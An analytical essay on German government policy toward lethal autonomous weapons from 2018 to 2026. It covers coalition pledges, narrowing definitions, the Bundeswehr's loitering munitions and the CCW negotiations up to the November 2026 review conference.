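Karl-Heinz Brunner of the SPD had called for a binding ban treaty as the aim. Seventeen months later, he told the Greens and the Left that their approach would not achieve the goal they shared. He said that only states that had never wanted autonomous weapons would join a treaty, while those that had or wanted them would stay out and do as they pleased. He argued that Germany had to persuade the second group, and that other governments valued it as a mediator because of its restraint. If it moved to one side of the debate, he said, it would lose access to governments on the other. He also described the 2019 consensus as something to build on.

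Brunner's argument works best against a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, of the kind Human Rights Watch had in mind. But the Greens had asked for negotiations within the CCW, where the reluctant states took part and could block any result. Supporting a mandate there would not have excluded them. Germany might have lost some goodwill as a mediator, though Brunner gave no example of Austria, Brazil or Chile being shut out. The coalition's rule that its groups vote together may explain his vote better than his speech does, but he defended the policy with some conviction.

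### The verdict on the 2021 agreement

Before the September 2021 election, campaigners had reason to expect better. Küchenmeister and colleagues recall that Keul and Kevin Kühnert, a deputy leader of the SPD, promised to support a ban binding under international law. The Greens' manifesto promised binding rules on autonomy in weapons and a binding ban on uses that violated ethical principles or international law.

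During the coalition talks, the German campaign proposed that the parties commit to a legally binding ban on autonomous weapons that operate unpredictably and can select and attack people, and to legally binding instruments for other weapons that select and attack targets without human control. This text was more precise than the campaigners' 2019 demands, and easier for a government to accept because it left room to regulate some systems without banning them. The negotiators did not adopt it, and used neither "legally binding" nor "meaningful human control".

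The German campaign said on 26 November, before the new government had taken office, that it was deeply disappointed. Küchenmeister said the new government was continuing the "irresponsible tradition" of its predecessors, who had refused to support binding bans. Marius Pletsch of the German peace society DFG-VK was more cautious, saying that the diplomatic stalemate would continue if Germany acted as unambitiously as the agreement read. Küchenmeister called on the new government to openly demand binding bans and rules at the CCW talks that December.

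## Where the two sides part, and what the record to 2026 shows

### Which weapons the pledge covers

In July 2018 the government told the Greens that it wanted to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons. In the preface to its answers in the Deutscher Bundestag paper, it limited this aim to conceivable future systems wholly beyond human decisions over life and death. It excluded weapons with only some autonomous functions, such as those for mine clearance, and "militärische Schutzsysteme" (military protection systems). When the Greens asked which Bundeswehr weapons were autonomous or semi-autonomous, the government replied that none were. It said the weapons were either remote-controlled or automated, meaning that they followed pre-programmed algorithms.

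The International Committee of the Red Cross counts as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself, as Fersen explains in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* (2026), an article for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a peace policy circle close to the SPD. The software need not be sophisticated, and many such weapons follow simple fixed rules. By this definition, armies have had autonomous weapons for years, including air defences and the systems tanks use to shoot down incoming projectiles.

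Eckert reports an example from the defence ministry in *Autonome Waffen* (2026), written for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV. On a ship, a person releases the defence system, which then fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. For the Red Cross, this is an autonomous weapon because software picks the target and when to fire. Under the 2018 answers, however, it is a protection system, so the pledge to outlaw autonomous weapons does not cover it.

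The ministry has since adopted an even narrower definition, agreed with the Foreign Office. It appears in a footnote to BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the ministry's artificial intelligence policy, in force since April 2026. To count as a lethal autonomous weapon, a system must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people only. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without human influence or control.

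| Definition | Ship's defence system, released by its crew | Loitering munition, sent to an area where software picks the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Government, 2018 | Excluded as a protection system | Probably excluded, since a commander chose to send it |
| Defence ministry, 2026 | Excluded, since its targets include missiles and drones | Excluded, since its targets are vehicles |

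Read strictly, the 2026 definition covers hardly any weapon an army would buy. A drone that hunted people would arguably be exempt if its makers had designed it equally to destroy lorries. A drone that killed anyone it found in an area an officer had chosen would arguably be exempt too, because choosing the area is a human influence.

The physicist Jürgen Altmann, a paper from the government's security policy academy (BAKS) and the Bundestag's technology assessment report had already criticised an earlier ministry definition as too narrow. Rubner mentioned this criticism on the Völkerrechtsblog in December 2020 and added that a similar definition Germany had submitted to the GGE left questions open. He also noted that every state in the CCW condemned these weapons, each under its own definition.

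The government has good reason not to ban air defence systems. Even Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org that argues for binding rules, accepts that missile defence can help to protect civilians. But the Red Cross, which defines autonomous weapons broadly, has since 2021 asked for a ban only on systems whose effects nobody can reliably predict and systems used against people, with strict limits on the rest. The German government can promise to ban all autonomous weapons because it defines them so narrowly.

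### What Germany has bought, and who controls it

The government could not give the same answer about the Bundeswehr today as it did in 2018. By March 2026 Germany had announced that it would buy loitering munitions. Otten, Hemmelgarn and colleagues (2026) called this remarkable in an AfD parliamentary question, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, given that earlier coalitions had hesitated for almost two decades to arm drones. In November the Bundeswehr was testing the HX-2, a loitering munition from the German company Helsing, with its tank brigade in Lithuania.

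A person still supervises the choice of target. Wiegold (2026) explains in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* that the software does much of the work of finding and assigning targets, while the operator only confirms or approves the steps. If enemy jamming then cuts the data link, the drone can fly the last stretch to its target on its own.

In *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), the Bundestag's research service considered the loss of a data link for autonomous weapons in general. The passage Wiegold quotes lists conditions that experts have proposed. The weapon should be limited to one specific target identified beforehand, and not search for anything that fits a general profile. It should act alone only within a very small area and for a very short time, and switch itself off or return when it reaches those limits. Its behaviour should remain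 predictable when a sensor fails.

Frank Sauer, of the Bundeswehr's university in Munich, concludes that the Bundeswehr's munition raises no problem of control if soldiers use it correctly. (Sauer and Wiegold host a podcast together, as Wiegold discloses.) His conclusion is convincing for a drone that loses its link after a person has confirmed the target, since it then works roughly like a homing missile. It would not hold if the software could look for a new target after the link failed. The conditions are also not legal duties, since the research service finds that the law does not prescribe which decisions a person must take part in, as long as the attack complies with humanitarian law.

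The ministry's policy allows more autonomy than the HX-2 seems to need. It distinguishes human control from human interaction and does not require interaction for every use of a weapon, although a person should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible. Less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. The ministry gave Eckert two examples of force that could be used without further human interaction. The first, against missiles approaching a ship, is sensible, but the second is suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers.

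Enemy positions usually have people in them, so the Red Cross would probably want to prohibit this second use. The use is also hard to reconcile with the government's 2018 answers, in which it rejected any weapon that takes the decision to use force against people away from humans. The ministry maintains that a person still makes the decision, but that is true only if one general release counts as the decision for every shot that follows. When Eckert asked which steps of an attack a person must decide, the spokeswoman said the ministry could not give a general answer.

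Eckert contrasts the new policy with a 2020 reply in which the government wrote that a human must decide, control and answer for "der Einsatz als solcher" (the deployment as such). The change is smaller than he suggests, because that phrase already referred to the whole deployment rather than each shot, and in 2026 the ministry made explicit what the older wording had allowed.

### Whether a treaty without the main powers is worth having

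Even a treaty on this narrow class of weapons would need states to join, and the government had always doubted that the important ones would. Rubner gave a fuller defence of the government's preference for non-binding rules than the government had given the Greens. He argued that states accept such rules more readily because they can depart from them if circumstances change, and governments that fear giving up a useful technology too early want that freedom. A non-binding text can also prepare the way for a treaty. Even if no treaty follows, its content may become customary law, the unwritten rules that states come to treat as binding. The Red Cross drew on many non-binding sources for its study of customary humanitarian law.

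Rubner also doubted that an agreement's legal form decides whether states comply, since states have broken arms control treaties and non-binding rules have had some good effects. He thought any agreement was better than none and urged the Foreign Ministry to get the best one it could, whatever its form.

The other side argues that a treaty eventually draws in hesitant states, and that a government that settles for a declaration has given up on a binding rule too soon. The Greens and the Left wanted a ban among willing states, outside the CCW if necessary. Rubner's main counter-example was the treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives. The treaty had 110 parties in 2020, but the main producers and users had not joined.

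If the test is whether those states join, the record has since become worse for the campaigners. The United States, which never joined, began supplying Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty. But a treaty can also change what outsiders do. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, decided to stop making the weapons and told investors that the political climate had made export approvals difficult to obtain. The treaty seems to have put some pressure on outsiders in peacetime, but much less once a large war in Europe made the weapons useful again.

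Investigators can photograph unexploded bomblets left in a field, but a wrecked drone may contain no trace of whether a person confirmed its target. Campaigners would therefore find it harder to shame a government that broke the rules on autonomous weapons, whether or not it had joined the treaty.

Rubner's case also has a weakness. He argued that a treaty would change little because he assumed that the states willing to join had neither the means nor the intention to build autonomous weapons. But Germany now has companies making loitering munitions and an army testing them, so a treaty that included it would restrain at least one state with something to give up.

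Some evidence also suggests that declarations matter. In February 2025 Germany endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, a political declaration made outside the CCW. The ministry's policy cites it as the source of a political commitment to human judgement and control appropriate to the context. German military rules thus draw on a non-binding text, as Rubner would have hoped. The ministry then used the flexibility of "appropriate to the context" to explain why some attacks need no human interaction.

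### Germany's position after 2019

The CCW parties never adopted the political declaration that Germany had planned as its first step. From 2022, in joint papers with France and other European states, Germany supported a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. This approach was closer to the pledge than the declaration was, because it included a prohibition from the start.

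However, France and Germany would ban only systems operating "vollständig außerhalb menschlicher Kontrolle" (completely outside human control), according to a Tagesspiegel report that Fersen cites. The 2021 coalition agreement also uses the word "completely". Fersen objects that this wording leaves out the many cases in which a person formally approves an attack but the machine proposes and sorts the targets and sets the pace. He doubts that a soldier who has to confirm a new target every few seconds is still deciding over life and death.

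Many states and organisations now favour two tiers of rules, which makes their positions look closer than they are. The Bundestag's research service describes the first tier as a ban on unpredictable weapons and on those that directly target people, but it takes this from papers by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. A weapon that attacks people within an area chosen by an officer would be banned under that version but allowed, with some restrictions, under the Franco-German one.

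In the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto, Germany voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons. These votes committed it to little, since the resolutions called for a report and consultations. In 2026, according to the Tagesspiegel, 163 states supported a call for an agreement from Geneva, while Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it.

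In Geneva, the GGE had a mandate from 2024 to 2026 to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. It adopted a report by consensus in September 2026. This could count as a success for the step-by-step approach, since the report contains a shared description of the weapons, which the parties had lacked for more than a decade. At least 70 states were now ready to negotiate a binding agreement on this basis. In 2018, 28 states had called for a ban, which is a somewhat different demand.

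But the United States and Russia had weakened the text before they accepted it. Rohrbach reports that the negotiators removed a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights, and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that three years of work had been considerably diluted in the last hours, as Fersen reported in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026). The German government had wanted rules that the major powers could accept, and the United States and Russia accepted even a non-binding text only after it was weakened.

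Eckert reports that Germany also argued in the Geneva talks that permanent direct human control was unnecessary. On its own, this position is defensible, since the Red Cross does not demand constant supervision of an air defence system either. However, Rubner had described Germany in 2020 as a mediator between supporters and opponents of a binding ban. By 2026, Germany had its own interest in how much control the rules would require.

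### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW's review conference open negotiations. Germany did not join them, though a state can support a mandate without proposing it. Belgium's participation is still striking because it was an early supporter of the Franco-German declaration. Belgium also belongs to both NATO and the EU, so neither membership would have prevented Germany from joining.

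At home, the government faced familiar demands. In a motion on the Bundestag's agenda for 12 November, the Left asked it to work for a legally binding ban and regulation, according to the parliamentary press notice *Linke fordert Verbot und Regulierung autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). On the same day, Human Rights Watch warned in *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026) that civilians would remain unprotected if the conference took no decisive action. Marxsen (2026) argued in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that Germany had to press hard for international regulation because the Bundeswehr intended to use weapons with autonomous capabilities. But the government stated that the legal requirements for armed unmanned systems were the same as for any other weapon, in an answer summarised in the Bundestag notice *Vorgaben beim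 Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026).

The conference opened on 16 November with 128 states entitled to block a decision. Russia's foreign ministry called negotiations on prohibitions premature, as France and Germany had in 2017. The Peruvian chair of the responsible committee had suggested drafting a new protocol by 2028. The parties did not commit to a protocol, but on 21 November they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

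"Elaborate" is about as ambiguous as "ächten". UN bodies instructed to elaborate a convention have gone on to write one, as with the 2024 cybercrime convention. But the CCW parties did not commit to binding rules, and taz's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026) reported that they had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on especially dangerous weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she conceded the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

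The outcome does not prove that Germany would have obtained a ban by demanding one earlier. Russia or the United States could have blocked a mandate in 2018 as easily as in 2026, and only a treaty outside the CCW would have avoided their veto. But the step-by-step approach can be judged by whether patience persuaded those two states to accept more. They agreed to further talks after using the consensus rule in September to remove safeguards from a non-binding text.

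As campaigners had predicted, autonomous weapons also came into use during the delay. The Tagesspiegel reported that armies were already using AI-supported autonomous combat drones in Ukraine and Sudan. Activists quoted by ABC News said more cautiously that drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widely used. On either account, a ban agreed in 2028 would come after the weapons were first used, as the 1925 ban on gas did.
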